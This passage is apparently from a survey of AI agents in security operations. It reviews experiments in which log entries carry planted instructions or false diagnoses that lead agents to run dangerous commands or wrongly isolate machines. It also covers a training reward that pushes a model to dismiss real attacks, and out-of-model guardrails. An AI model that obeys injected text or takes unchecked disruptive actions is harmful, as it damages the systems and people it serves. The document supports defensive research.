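*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured whether agents would run a harmful command. Eight language models investigated faults in a cloud service, with tools for reading logs and changing the system. Each model faced 32 attacks five times, for a total of 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

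In the main condition, the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. In another, they required it to report its findings without fixing anything. Shah also tested the agents on logs that contained realistic errors but no attack.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told not to carry out fixes | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
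|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

When told not to carry out fixes, seven of the eight models almost never ran the planted command, but Llama still ran it in 30% of trials. The instruction is therefore no substitute for removing the agent's tools, and it also stops the agent from responding to a real attack. Shah counted the commands agents ran but did not score their written reports, so an agent that ran nothing may still have recommended the attacker's fix to a person.

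Agents sometimes noticed an attack and still ran dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 31 trials. It ran none on harmless logs, which suggests that the injected text influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret because it ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on manipulated ones, so most of its risky behaviour may have been unrelated to the attack. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the most obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

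The filters sold by cloud companies did poorly here too. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, while Amazon's does not inspect what an agent's tools return. Every filter Shah could test recognised the same text when given it without the surrounding log.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested agents on stopping an intrusion, whereas Shah's agents were maintaining a cloud service. The simulated attacker keeps advancing while the defender investigates. The defender can read logs, alerts and e-mails, and can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Each of four models played 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

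| Model | Episodes with at least one wrong containment action | Average step of first containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Acted on details from injected text that fitted the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 20% |

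Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also isolated or blocked things unrelated to it, often without checking first. Crude injections succeeded 0% to 7% of the time, while injected text that fitted the incident led to a wrong action in 15% to 25% of cases. Wrong containment was far more common than successful injection, which suggests that much of the damage came from the models acting too hastily. But every scenario contained injected text, so the experiment does not show how often the models would have overreacted without it.

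Barnes's scoring formula would not have discouraged that haste. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.07 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.37, although GPT-5.2 took wrong containment actions in nearly twice as many episodes. The formula rewards each correct action and caps the penalty for wrong ones, so an agent can score well by acting against everything. CAGE 2's flat penalty for restoring a machine is a related fault.

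Nguyen showed that manipulated logs could make a working detection and response system take harmful actions. The manipulation succeeded in three of eight scenarios, and in one the system blocked its own network gateway. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, researchers from the security company Tenet showed AI agents carrying out instructions preserved in records of blocked requests, according to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, presented at the same conference, tested which attacker-written log fields reach and influence the agents in a real company's security system.

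### Whether stronger models resist better

Several of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and companies have released much stronger models since. A high attack success rate against them may be weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against an agent installed in December 2026.

Resistance to direct orders has improved. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would make an undefended model label 92% of attacks harmless, but the real model labelled none of them harmless. Shah's range from 0% to 86.2% shows how much the choice of model matters, even if, as the AI Now Institute argues, no current model can reliably separate instructions from data.

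Comparisons between models are fairest within a single study, where the attacks and scoring stay the same. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, false diagnoses succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the false entries looked out of place, but it still accepted most of them. A more capable model is not always more resistant. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smaller model from the same company, ran it in none.

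Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, repeated this kind of test in November 2026 with Google's Gemini 4, which is newer than any model named in the studies above. Canale simulated a 200-employee company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Other software combined suspicious events into alerts, and the language model then decided whether each alert should reach an analyst.

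Fixed orders planted in the logs almost never worked. They made Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller and cheaper model, close one case and had no effect on Gemini 4. Canale then used an attacker that could see the model's verdict and try again with a different cover story (an innocent explanation for the suspicious activity). The table leaves out cases the model had already closed without manipulation.

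| Model | Attacks closed after one cover story | Attacks closed after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22% | 56% within eight attempts |
| Gemini 4 | 17% | 17% within four attempts |

After one attempt, about 6 of 27 attacks had succeeded against flash-lite and 4 of 24 against Gemini 4, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 4's advantage appears when the attacker tries again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, about 52% of the attacks on Gemini 4 would have succeeded within four attempts, but no more succeeded after the first attempt. Repeated attempts did raise the success rate against flash-lite, though to less than the 87% that independent attempts would have produced.

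Gemini 4 therefore seems vulnerable only in particular cases. A defender cannot rely on this too heavily, because Canale gave the attacker only half as many attempts against Gemini 4, and the attacker was a small model. On the other hand, Gemini 4 ran at low reasoning effort and might resist better at a higher setting.

### Attacks lost without manipulation

Canale also measured what the models did when nobody tried to deceive them. In one two-day simulation, the detection software found 39 attacks but also raised about 33 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to about three a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, so no analyst would have seen those attacks. Flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of them.

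An attacker facing Gemini 4 in that system would have escaped nearly a third of the time without injecting any text, and perfect resistance to prompt injection would not change that figure. A study that does not test the same attacks without injected text may therefore count the model's own mistakes as successful manipulation.

Training can make this worse. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. The main part of the reward was:

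| Model's decision | If the alert is a false alarm | If the alert is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | +1 | −1 |
| Send it to an analyst for review | 0 | +0.5 |

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever

1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4.

A model that maximised this reward would close an alert it thought had a 39% chance of being a real attack, which few security teams would accept.

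After training on examples alone, the small model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen in training. Canale ran the reinforcement learning six times from that starting point, and the share rose every time, to between 43% and 86%. A second round of training on examples instead reduced the share to 13%.

The reward is a plausible explanation, but Canale could not confirm it. Multiplying the penalty for closing a real attack by five lowers the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.15, but the results were mixed, and in two runs the model still closed 43% and 70% of the unfamiliar attacks. Part of the reason may be that the training method scores each answer relative to a small group of other answers, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. The model also trained on only a few dozen groups of answers in each run.

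Finally, Canale compared a system that contained attacks automatically, on the model's verdict, with one in which a person reviewed every alert. The automatic system contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and needed 6 human reviews a day, while the human reviewers contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. Of the automatic system's 16 actions a day, two hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. CrowdStrike reported an average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move to a second machine, of 29 minutes for 2025. That is about as long as the human median, so many intruders would already have moved before a reviewer contained them. The automatic system's median was 20 minutes shorter than the average breakout time, but the system failed to contain 15 attacks that the reviewers stopped.

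## Limits enforced outside the language model

Even the models that best resisted manipulated logs sometimes ran a dangerous command or dismissed a real attack. A designer can assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and use deterministic software to control which actions the model can carry out. Deterministic software gives the same output for the same input, and no wording in a log entry can change its rules.

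### Treating the model as untrusted

Databases once had a flaw much like prompt injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by passing the command and the typed text to the database separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they have no separate channel for commands. David C calls them "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fix the flaw completely. Filters for known bad phrases are a weak defence because attackers can reword a phrase in endless ways.

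David C advises designers to limit a model's tools according to what an attacker could do with direct access to them. His article quotes a rule that lowers the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This rule suits an assistant that reads e-mail from strangers, but a defence agent following it could not respond to attacks, because it has to read log entries written by attackers, who have no right to isolate a machine. Designers of defence agents therefore let the model keep some privileges and restrict how it can use them.

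The most common restriction is a closed action vocabulary, a fixed list of the only actions the agent can take. The command language OpenC2 is a published example. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.1* defines 20 actions and forbids adding more. Each command pairs an action with a type of target, such as a file or a range of addresses, and can include a duration so that a block expires automatically. However, the 20 actions include *delete* and *update*, so a closed list alone does not make the agent safe.

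### One alert, step by step

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a much shorter list with several other checks. The system uses a 14-billion-parameter language model to analyse alerts. Suppose an outsider is guessing passwords on one of a company's servers.

| Step | What happens to the alert | What does the work |
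|---|---|---|
| Grouping | A central manager combines the failed logins into one incident | Ordinary software |
| Input screening | A check looks for instructions hidden in the log text and ends the request if it finds any | Language model |
| Choice of action | The model analyses the incident and chooses "block address", with the address it has read in the log | Language model |
| Output screening | A check looks for personal data and network details in the reply | Language model |
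| Argument check | The manager confirms that the action is on the list and that the address has a valid form | Ordinary software |
| Command template | The manager inserts the address into a prepared firewall command and checks the result for forbidden programs and symbols | Ordinary software |
| Approval | An analyst accepts or rejects the command | A person |

The model can choose from six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It never writes the command itself, so a misled model can affect only the choice of action and the target. The manager also limits how many actions it sends at once and how soon it can repeat one against the same target.

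Both screening steps use a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead them too. When input screening blocks a request, the main model never sees the alert and the system returns a standard refusal. The blocked alert then needs to go to an analyst. Otherwise, an attacker could keep a real attack from being examined by including text that the screen is sure to block.

### What screening gained and cost

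Koutidis and colleagues tested the screening on 200 hostile texts and 1,000 harmless log lines. They used NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs, with few changes to its default settings. They also tried two cheaper arrangements.

| Arrangement | Hostile texts caught | Harmless lines blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
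| Full screening | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Pattern filter, then full screening | 95.0% | 0.1% | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model, then full screening of suspicious texts only | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

Screening is slow because a harmless request needs three consecutive calls to the language model. A blocked request needs only one and takes about half a second. In one case in twenty, the delay exceeded 27 seconds, the time the fastest intruder in CrowdStrike's figures took to reach a second machine. At the median speed, a single computer handling one request at a time would process about 6,100 a day. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system suits responses that can wait for a person, but not decisions such as whether to let somebody log in.

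The small model saved time by passing most texts as harmless, including many that were hostile. When the researchers also sent the texts it had passed to full screening, the system caught 95.0% again but needed more calls than full screening alone. The pattern filter uses no language model and recognised all 50 texts the researchers had disguised, for example with look-alike letters. They had designed it to undo the same four disguises, so this result does not show how it would handle a new one.

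The choice of hostile texts leaves a larger gap in the evidence. The researchers took jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot produce harmful material, from three general collections and embedded them in text that looked like log entries. Such prompts are out of place in a log. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues used against repair agents look more like ordinary log content, and most of them got past existing detectors. The rise from 25.0% to 94.5% is therefore little evidence of how well the screen handles false diagnoses. The screen also examines each request separately, so it could miss a message spread over several log entries.

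### Forty-one proposed actions

Koutidis and colleagues then ran the control system on 54 simulated alerts from three kinds of attack. The model proposed 41 actions, each 19 to 58 seconds after the alert. Every action needed approval, and the system carried out none.

| Attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right action and right target |
| Malicious remote control of a machine | 1 order to stop a process | Right action, wrong target |
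| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong action; the model should have disabled the account |

In the second case, the model took the target from a field that described the alert instead of using the process number in the log. The argument check would have rejected the command because the target was not in the form of a process number. It would not have caught the number of a different process, which would have had the right form.

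The researchers count the four wrong blocks as contained because blocking an address is on the list of permitted actions. But no automatic check would have stopped them, so an analyst would have had to notice that the proposed action did not fit the attack. Each block would have cut off the attacker's current address but left the stolen account working, so the attacker could have logged in again from another address.

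The test also gives little information about missed responses. The 14 alerts about remote control led to only one proposed action. One action may be reasonable if the alerts described the same event, but a closed vocabulary cannot make a model act when it should.

### A valid command with the wrong target

Software can easily check a target's form, but it needs evidence to confirm that the target is the right one. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) proposes that software compare the target with the records the agent has read and reject it if it does not appear in them. This would catch an address that the model invented or miscopied.

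Two agents defended a small company network in 18 simulated attacks, using three different language models. The agents had to submit a structured report before the system would block anything. In 13 trials, the system blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after the agent began, and every block had the right target. In four trials, the system rejected the report because it was not in the required form, and in one the agent decided not to act. Those five attacks ran to completion, each infecting seven machines and stealing four files.

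A strict format can therefore let an attack through. One of the rejected agents had produced eight valid reports during its investigation but included none in its final answer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and other computer systems, treats repeated refusals that delay a correct response as a failure that designers should measure. The problem may shrink as models improve. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, accounted for three of the four malformed reports, and the newer GPT-5.2 for none.

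In another trial, an infected web server was sending data to an outside address that also received the company's own monitoring traffic. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring. The agent found that the two kinds of traffic used different ports, the numbers that separate one service from another, and asked the system to block only the port the attacker was using.

The live system did not yet compare targets with records. Barbieri and colleagues did this after the trials, using saved data, so the check could not have prevented a wrong block. It also offers little protection when an attacker has put a healthy machine's name into the records. The trials included no prompt injection and no periods without an attack, so they do not measure how often the system blocks a target wrongly.

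### Agent-Lock: limits on damage over time

A series of permitted actions can cause harm even when each action is harmless on its own. For example, isolating one laptop inconveniences only one employee, but an agent that keeps isolating laptops can close the whole office. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a system called Agent-Lock that also takes the agent's previous actions into account.

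Agent-Lock keeps a record of the company outside the language model. The record includes how critical each machine is, what each account is for, which maintenance work managers have approved and which connections the security team depends on. The agent proposes an action with its evidence, and the software allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

The checks take place in three stages:

- *Input.* Agent-Lock removes text that resembles an instruction from fields that outsiders can write to, and labels each field with its source.
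- *Single action.* It checks the target's importance, whether the action conflicts with approved maintenance, and whether the evidence comes from a trusted source. It never allows the agent to isolate or shut down a machine in the most critical group, called Tier 0, and treats any unlisted machine as if it belonged there.
- *Sequence.* It limits the number of disruptive actions in a given period, passes the decision to a person after more than three medium-risk actions in a minute, and blocks any series of actions that would cut off login or monitoring services.

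Suppose two routes lead to the monitoring service. Agent-Lock can allow the agent to block one because the service remains available through the other. If the agent later tries to block the second route, Agent-Lock must refuse because that would disconnect the service. A check that evaluated each action separately would have allowed both.

A budget on disruptive actions limits the harm an attacker can provoke. In the laptop example, where isolating a clean laptop causes a loss of 20, suppose the agent may isolate five laptops an hour. An attacker who stages evidence against 50 clean laptops can then cause a loss of 100 in the first hour instead of 1,000. But if all 50 laptops really are compromised, 45 stay connected, and isolating them would have avoided a loss of 45 × 80 = 3,600. The budget therefore also helps a fast-moving intruder unless a person takes over quickly.

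Budgets can also limit mistakes and changes separately. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) allows its trained defenders 10 wrongful responses and 20 firewall changes in each CAGE 4 episode, alongside a limit on downtime.

### The proof and its conditions

Addington proves that no action Agent-Lock allows can disrupt a Tier 0 machine. The proof assumes that the list of Tier 0 machines is correct, that the tools have no unexpected side effects, that the attacker cannot alter the list or Agent-Lock itself, and that the attacker falsifies at most one log record for each decision. The last assumption seems unnecessary. The rule depends only on the proposed action and its target, so more false records would not change the result.

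The assumption about side effects matters more, because the rule examines only the machine that a command names. A firewall change on another device could cut off a Tier 0 server without naming it. Agent-Lock relies on its connection check to prevent this, and that check needs an accurate map of the network. The list of machines can also be out of date. Agent-Lock copies it from the company's records once an hour and can keep each entry for another hour, so a machine that takes on a critical role might keep its old label for up to two hours.

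The rule also benefits an intruder who has taken over a Tier 0 server, since the agent can never isolate that server. In the published procedure, the model receives an error when an action is blocked, and a person is called only after a decision to escalate. A company would therefore need a separate alarm for this case. Another option is a milder response than isolation. Microsoft describes a Defender feature that blocks an attacker's activity on such servers while keeping essential services running.

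### How Agent-Lock adjusts its trust in evidence

After each response, Agent-Lock revises its trust in the sources that supplied the evidence. Trust in a source, *τ*, runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to

new *τ* = (1 − *η*) × old *τ* + *η* × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the evidence proved sound and 0 if it did not, and *η* sets how fast trust changes. Suppose *τ* is 0.8, *η* is 0.1 and a disruptive action needs a trust of at least 0.7. One bad outcome lowers *τ* to 0.72 and another lowers it to about 0.65, after which the source can no longer justify such an action. Two good outcomes would then raise it to about 0.71.

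This helps when a source becomes unreliable, for example through misconfiguration. But an attacker who repeatedly causes false alarms through a good source could make Agent-Lock disregard that source. The fixed rule for Tier 0 does not depend on trust, so changes in *τ* cannot weaken it.

### Agent-Lock in tests

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 artificial incidents, running each five times with GPT-4 as the agent. The incidents were 20 real threats, 15 unusual but harmless events, 10 logs with prompt injections and 5 with false evidence against the company's own machines. "Format check only" in the table means the software checked the form of each proposed action but not the evidence or the target.

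| Measure | No limits | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a harmless event | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a hostile log | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid responses and added an average delay of 54 milliseconds, which is small compared with the two to five seconds GPT-4 took to answer. Checking only the format of an action helped little because most harmful actions were well formed.

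The experiment included only 15 hostile logs. Even if each is an independent test, finding no violations is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 18% (at the 95% confidence level). Addington also tested only the checks on single actions, not the budgets or the rules about sequences, which are the most original part of the design.

When Addington switched off the check on the source of the evidence, 8 of the 10 prompt injections succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because it would be 53% of the 15 hostile logs, more than twice the rate for the agent with no limits. The two measurements may count success differently. The result suggests that the source check provides most of the protection against injection, but in Addington's published example rule, the software takes the name of the source from the model's own proposal. The check would be reliable only if the software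 also looked up the record and confirmed where it came from.

### SOCpilot: checking a plan against policy

A company can also apply its rules before an analyst sees the agent's advice. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to write response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The models could choose from five actions: collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrators' passwords, block an outgoing connection and restore a machine.

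SOCpilot checks each plan against four rules. Certain attacks require isolation, the agent must collect evidence before restoring a machine, and both isolation and restoration need approval. It corrects a plan by adding a missing step or removing a forbidden one. For example, if a plan only restores a machine, SOCpilot adds a step to collect evidence and, if nobody has approved the restoration, removes it.

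The experiment gives a strong reason to keep the rules outside the prompt. Each model wrote one set of plans without seeing the rules and another with the rules in its instructions. Including the rules lowered the share of plans that broke a rule from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times, Claude's rate stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, so the increase was not due to chance. They did not establish its cause.

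SOCpilot changed 56% of the 800 plans and removed 466 actions: 431 restorations and 35 isolations. No plan lost a step that the company's analysts had taken in the same incident, but these removals could not have caused such a loss. The analysts' records contain no restorations, and the number of removed isolations matches the number that only the models had proposed.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. None of the analysts' 200 plans broke a rule, but the researchers had no access to the company's approval records and inferred approval from the type of task. A removed action may also have had an approval that the published data omit. A company could set SOCpilot to send such actions to an analyst instead of removing them. This would keep useful proposals, but analysts would have had to make 466 extra decisions across the 800 plans.

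SOCpilot can only enforce rules that somebody has written. In 515 plans, the model left out resetting administrators' passwords where the analysts had reset them, and the software did not add this step because no rule required it. The rules on compulsory isolation and the order of steps were never triggered in the main experiment, though they worked in separate checks. Barbieri and colleagues did not include hostile inputs, and nobody carried out the plans.

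### AIOpsShield: removing what outsiders wrote

The designs above mostly restrict the agent's output. AIOpsShield, the placeholder method that Pasquini and colleagues used to stop all their own attacks, instead removes outsiders' text before the model can read it. Because it does this without checking whether the text is hostile, it can stop false explanations that look like ordinary log entries.

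Before the agent starts work, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, such as web forms and addresses. It then searches all the telemetry for the marker to find the entries where outsiders can insert text. A language model turns each of these entries into a template that separates the outsider's text from the rest, and the software tests the template on random text. Attackers have no access to this stage, so using a language model here carries little risk of manipulation, although Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check the templates.

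When the agent later requests telemetry, the software replaces any text supplied by outsiders with neutral labels. A username might become "User#12", and it gets the same label every time. The agent can see that one user caused 50 errors without reading the name that user entered. Human investigators can still read the original records.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. To test whether AIOpsShield makes an agent less effective, Pasquini and colleagues gave an agent 12 ordinary faults to investigate, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, even without AIOpsShield the agent failed all three runs on five of the faults, so those five could not show a drop in performance.

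The faults were also ones that text written by outsiders does little to explain, such as a misconfigured port. In a security investigation, that text is often the evidence. A web request may contain the attack, and a strange username may be the best clue to who is behind a series of logins. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to work against security agents too, but they did not measure how well such an agent would investigate intrusions with that text removed.

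AIOpsShield protects only the fields it found during preparation, and its search can overlook some. It can also miss entries too irregular for a template, and a software update that changes a log's format would require new templates. It does not protect against an attacker who has tampered with the agent's tools. An intruder who already controls a machine may also be able to write to fields that an ordinary visitor cannot reach.

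### What each design can stop

| Design | Misleading input | Forbidden action | Harmful sequence | Permitted action on the wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained-action system | Stops many obvious injections; not tested on false explanations | Stops anything outside six kinds of action | Limits the number and repetition of actions; not tested | Stops only targets with the wrong form; the rest depends on an analyst |
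| Agent-Lock | Removes apparent instructions and rejects evidence from untrusted sources | Stops it, if the company's records are correct | Has budgets and protects key connections; not tested | Protects critical machines, but not an ordinary laptop |
| SOCpilot | No protection | Removes actions that need approval and lack it | Can correct the order of steps; never needed in the main experiment | No protection |
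| AIOpsShield | Removes outsiders' text from known fields | No protection | No protection | Helps only if that text caused the error |

The designs act at different points, so a company could use several together. AIOpsShield would remove a planted explanation, and Agent-Lock would protect the most important servers if one got through. Nobody has yet measured how well such a combination works, and adding the reported success rates would be misleading because the researchers used different attacks, models and definitions of success.

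The staged logins against the laptop in the accounts department would still be a problem for all four. AIOpsShield would replace the usernames with labels, but the agent would still see a burst of failed logins. The logins really took place, so the log is accurate and Agent-Lock would have no basis for treating its source as untrusted. Isolation is a permitted action, the laptop is not critical and the budget for the hour may be unused. If the company required approval, SOCpilot would remove the isolation or refer it to an analyst, who would see the same convincing log. Without that requirement, the agent would isolate a clean laptop while following all its rules.

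## How safe response is tested

An agent that isolates a clean laptop can still score well on a test that mainly counts stopped attacks. To judge whether its responses are safe, evaluators also need to measure how much service users lose and how much of that loss the agent caused.

### What a single score hides

The organisers of CAGE 2 ranked defenders by their total reward over games of 30, 50 and 100 steps. A defender could lose about 20 points by making 20 needless restorations, by letting an attacker control one company server for 20 steps, or by letting the attacker disrupt the factory server for two steps. A defender that restores too much could therefore get the same score as one that restores too little, even though they need opposite corrections.

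The total can also make a very disruptive defender look respectable. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, list the scores of the organisers' sample defenders, one of which had no response except *Restore*. It lost 824 points, while a defender that did nothing lost 3,112. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that constant restoration had removed three quarters of the harm. (The best entries lost fewer than 60 points.)

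### Networks that differ from the simulator

Researchers train defenders in simulators because training on real machines takes too long. Wolk and colleagues cite an experiment in which one episode on a small network of virtual machines took 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, a million episodes would take 38 to 57 years on a single copy of the network. Defenders therefore learn in a simulator and then have to work on a network that may differ from it.

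Wolk and colleagues changed the simulated network after training to see how much such differences matter. In one version, they changed the routes between machines and swapped four office computers that ran different operating systems. In another, they swapped two company servers, and in a third, they only added routes by which the attacker could reach those servers. The table gives total scores, where 0 is perfect.

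| Defender | Original network | Office computers exchanged | Company servers exchanged | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble that came second in the contest | −57.1 | −140.9 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Policy trained on a series of different set-ups | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Policy trained on a random mix of both attackers | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

(For the ensemble with exchanged office computers, the paper prints a total of −166.2, but the six scores behind it add up to −140.9, which the table uses.)

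The ensemble did best of the three defenders on the original network but worst on both networks with exchanged machines. Its observations contained a fixed set of bits for each named machine, so it had learned habits that suited particular machines. A decoy also works only on the right operating system, so the ensemble's decoy habits were useless on the exchanged servers. Wolk and colleagues consider the added routes the most realistic change, because an organisation usually knows what its machines run but may not know every path between them. With the added routes, the three defenders lost only 1% to 25% more than before.

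Another test used a less efficient version of the Meander attacker, which wasted moves on machines it already controlled. A defender that did nothing lost 18% less against this version than against the original. The ensemble lost 38% more, probably because the new attacker also returned to machines that the defender had cleaned, which neither attacker in the ensemble's training had done. The increase was only about seven points over 100 steps, but it shows that a weaker attacker can still cause a trained defender larger losses.

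Later researchers tried to make policies depend less on named machines. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, worked with CAGE 4, where five agents defend parts of a network that differ in size and layout. Their agent turns its observation into a graph of machines and events, then picks one of five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine, which ordinary software identifies from the alerts. One trained agent could therefore defend all five parts.

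Compared with doing nothing, this agent reduced the loss by 69%, while agents of the usual design reduced it by 58%. It acted in 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about a third for the usual agents. But it had trained on all five parts of the network, so the experiment shows that one policy can suit several layouts, but the policy was not tested on an unfamiliar layout. The best contest entries also scored higher than this agent.

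Some newer environments narrow the gap between simulated and real networks by using one network description for both the simulator and a set of virtual machines. CyberWheel is one of these, but Lazer and colleagues note that its results still depend on the chosen scenarios and on assumptions about what the detectors pick up.

### Running the defender with no attack

In April 2025, the British defence company QinetiQ described a broader test process that it had developed for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and tried on agents that other companies had trained. QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* explains that one part of the research programme supplies the agents and another evaluates them. QinetiQ leads the evaluation and also provides the environments in which the agents train, so the evaluators are independent of the agents but not of the simulator.

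The process has six phases, during which evaluators identify the main risks and update their estimates as evidence comes in. They mainly measure mission success, meaning how well the people on the network can still do their work. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), a paper from the same programme, commercial response software does not take the mission into account. *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency* (2024) describes QinetiQ's simulator, PrimAITE, which includes ordinary users whose traffic the attacker can block. Evaluators can therefore count lost work as well as compromised machines.

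QinetiQ compares the network in four conditions. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Condition | Share of users' tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No attack, no defender | 98% |
| Attack, no defender | 60% |
| Attack, with defender | 85% |
| No attack, with defender | 90% |

During the attack, the defender raises the share of completed tasks by 25 percentage points. The result is still 13 points below normal, but this comparison doesn't show how much of that loss comes from the attacker and how much from the defender. When there is no attack, the drop from 98% to 90% must come from the defender. It may have blocked a user's connection or restored a healthy server after a false alarm.

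These figures also show when the defender is worth having. Let *q* be the share of time during which the network is under attack. The defender does more good than harm if

25*q* > 8(1 − *q*), or *q* > 8/33,

which is about 0.24. In this example, a network that was under attack for less than a quarter of the time would do better without the defender, even though the defender performs well during attacks. A test that consisted only of attacks would never reveal this.

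QinetiQ has not published its results for the four conditions, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much harm its agents did. The company retested the best agent in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. It reported that PalisAIDE and PrimAITE were configured differently, and concluded that more varied training could make the agents more robust.

### When the security product also acts

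On a company network, a defence agent may have to work alongside other software that responds to attacks. Prinos and Brush (2026) studied this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* using Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that monitors and protects the computers it runs on. Two language-model agents chose which of the product's protection rules to switch on. The researchers left the product's automatic response feature, which can block users and isolate machines, at its default setting of full automation.

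An automated attack tool ran 20 times over nine days against a laboratory network of eight machines. In the runs after the agents had begun to choose rules, the product recorded 4,758 blocks. The agents' rules accounted for 51 of them, and an automatic feature of Microsoft's software made the rest. That feature's share in individual trials ranged from 28.6% to 100%, so an evaluator who credited the agent with every block would often have mistaken the software's work for the agent's.

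The product's behaviour also changed during the study, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. On 18 May, before either agent had changed anything, the automatic feature blocked 111 actions by users it had contained. Two days later, with the same settings, it blocked 991. In one trial, the main types of these blocks fell from 991 to 305 after an agent deployed its rules. In the next comparison, they rose from 111 to 387, although the agent had chosen the same three protections.

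In early trials, the product stopped the attack tool almost immediately, partly because old alerts had raised its estimate of the risk to each machine. This left the researchers with nearly empty results, so from the third comparison on, they cleared the alerts and released isolated machines between runs. Software could do most of this, but a person had to release blocked users in the product's web portal. An agent working with this product therefore could not have reversed a mistaken block on a user by itself.

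The product's logs were also hard to interpret. A rule against password theft triggered 55 times, mostly on ordinary Windows processes, and never within a minute of a matching attack step. This suggests the rule interferes with normal activity without stopping the attacker. However, the product reports such an event at most once an hour for each process, so its log may have left out correct blocks.

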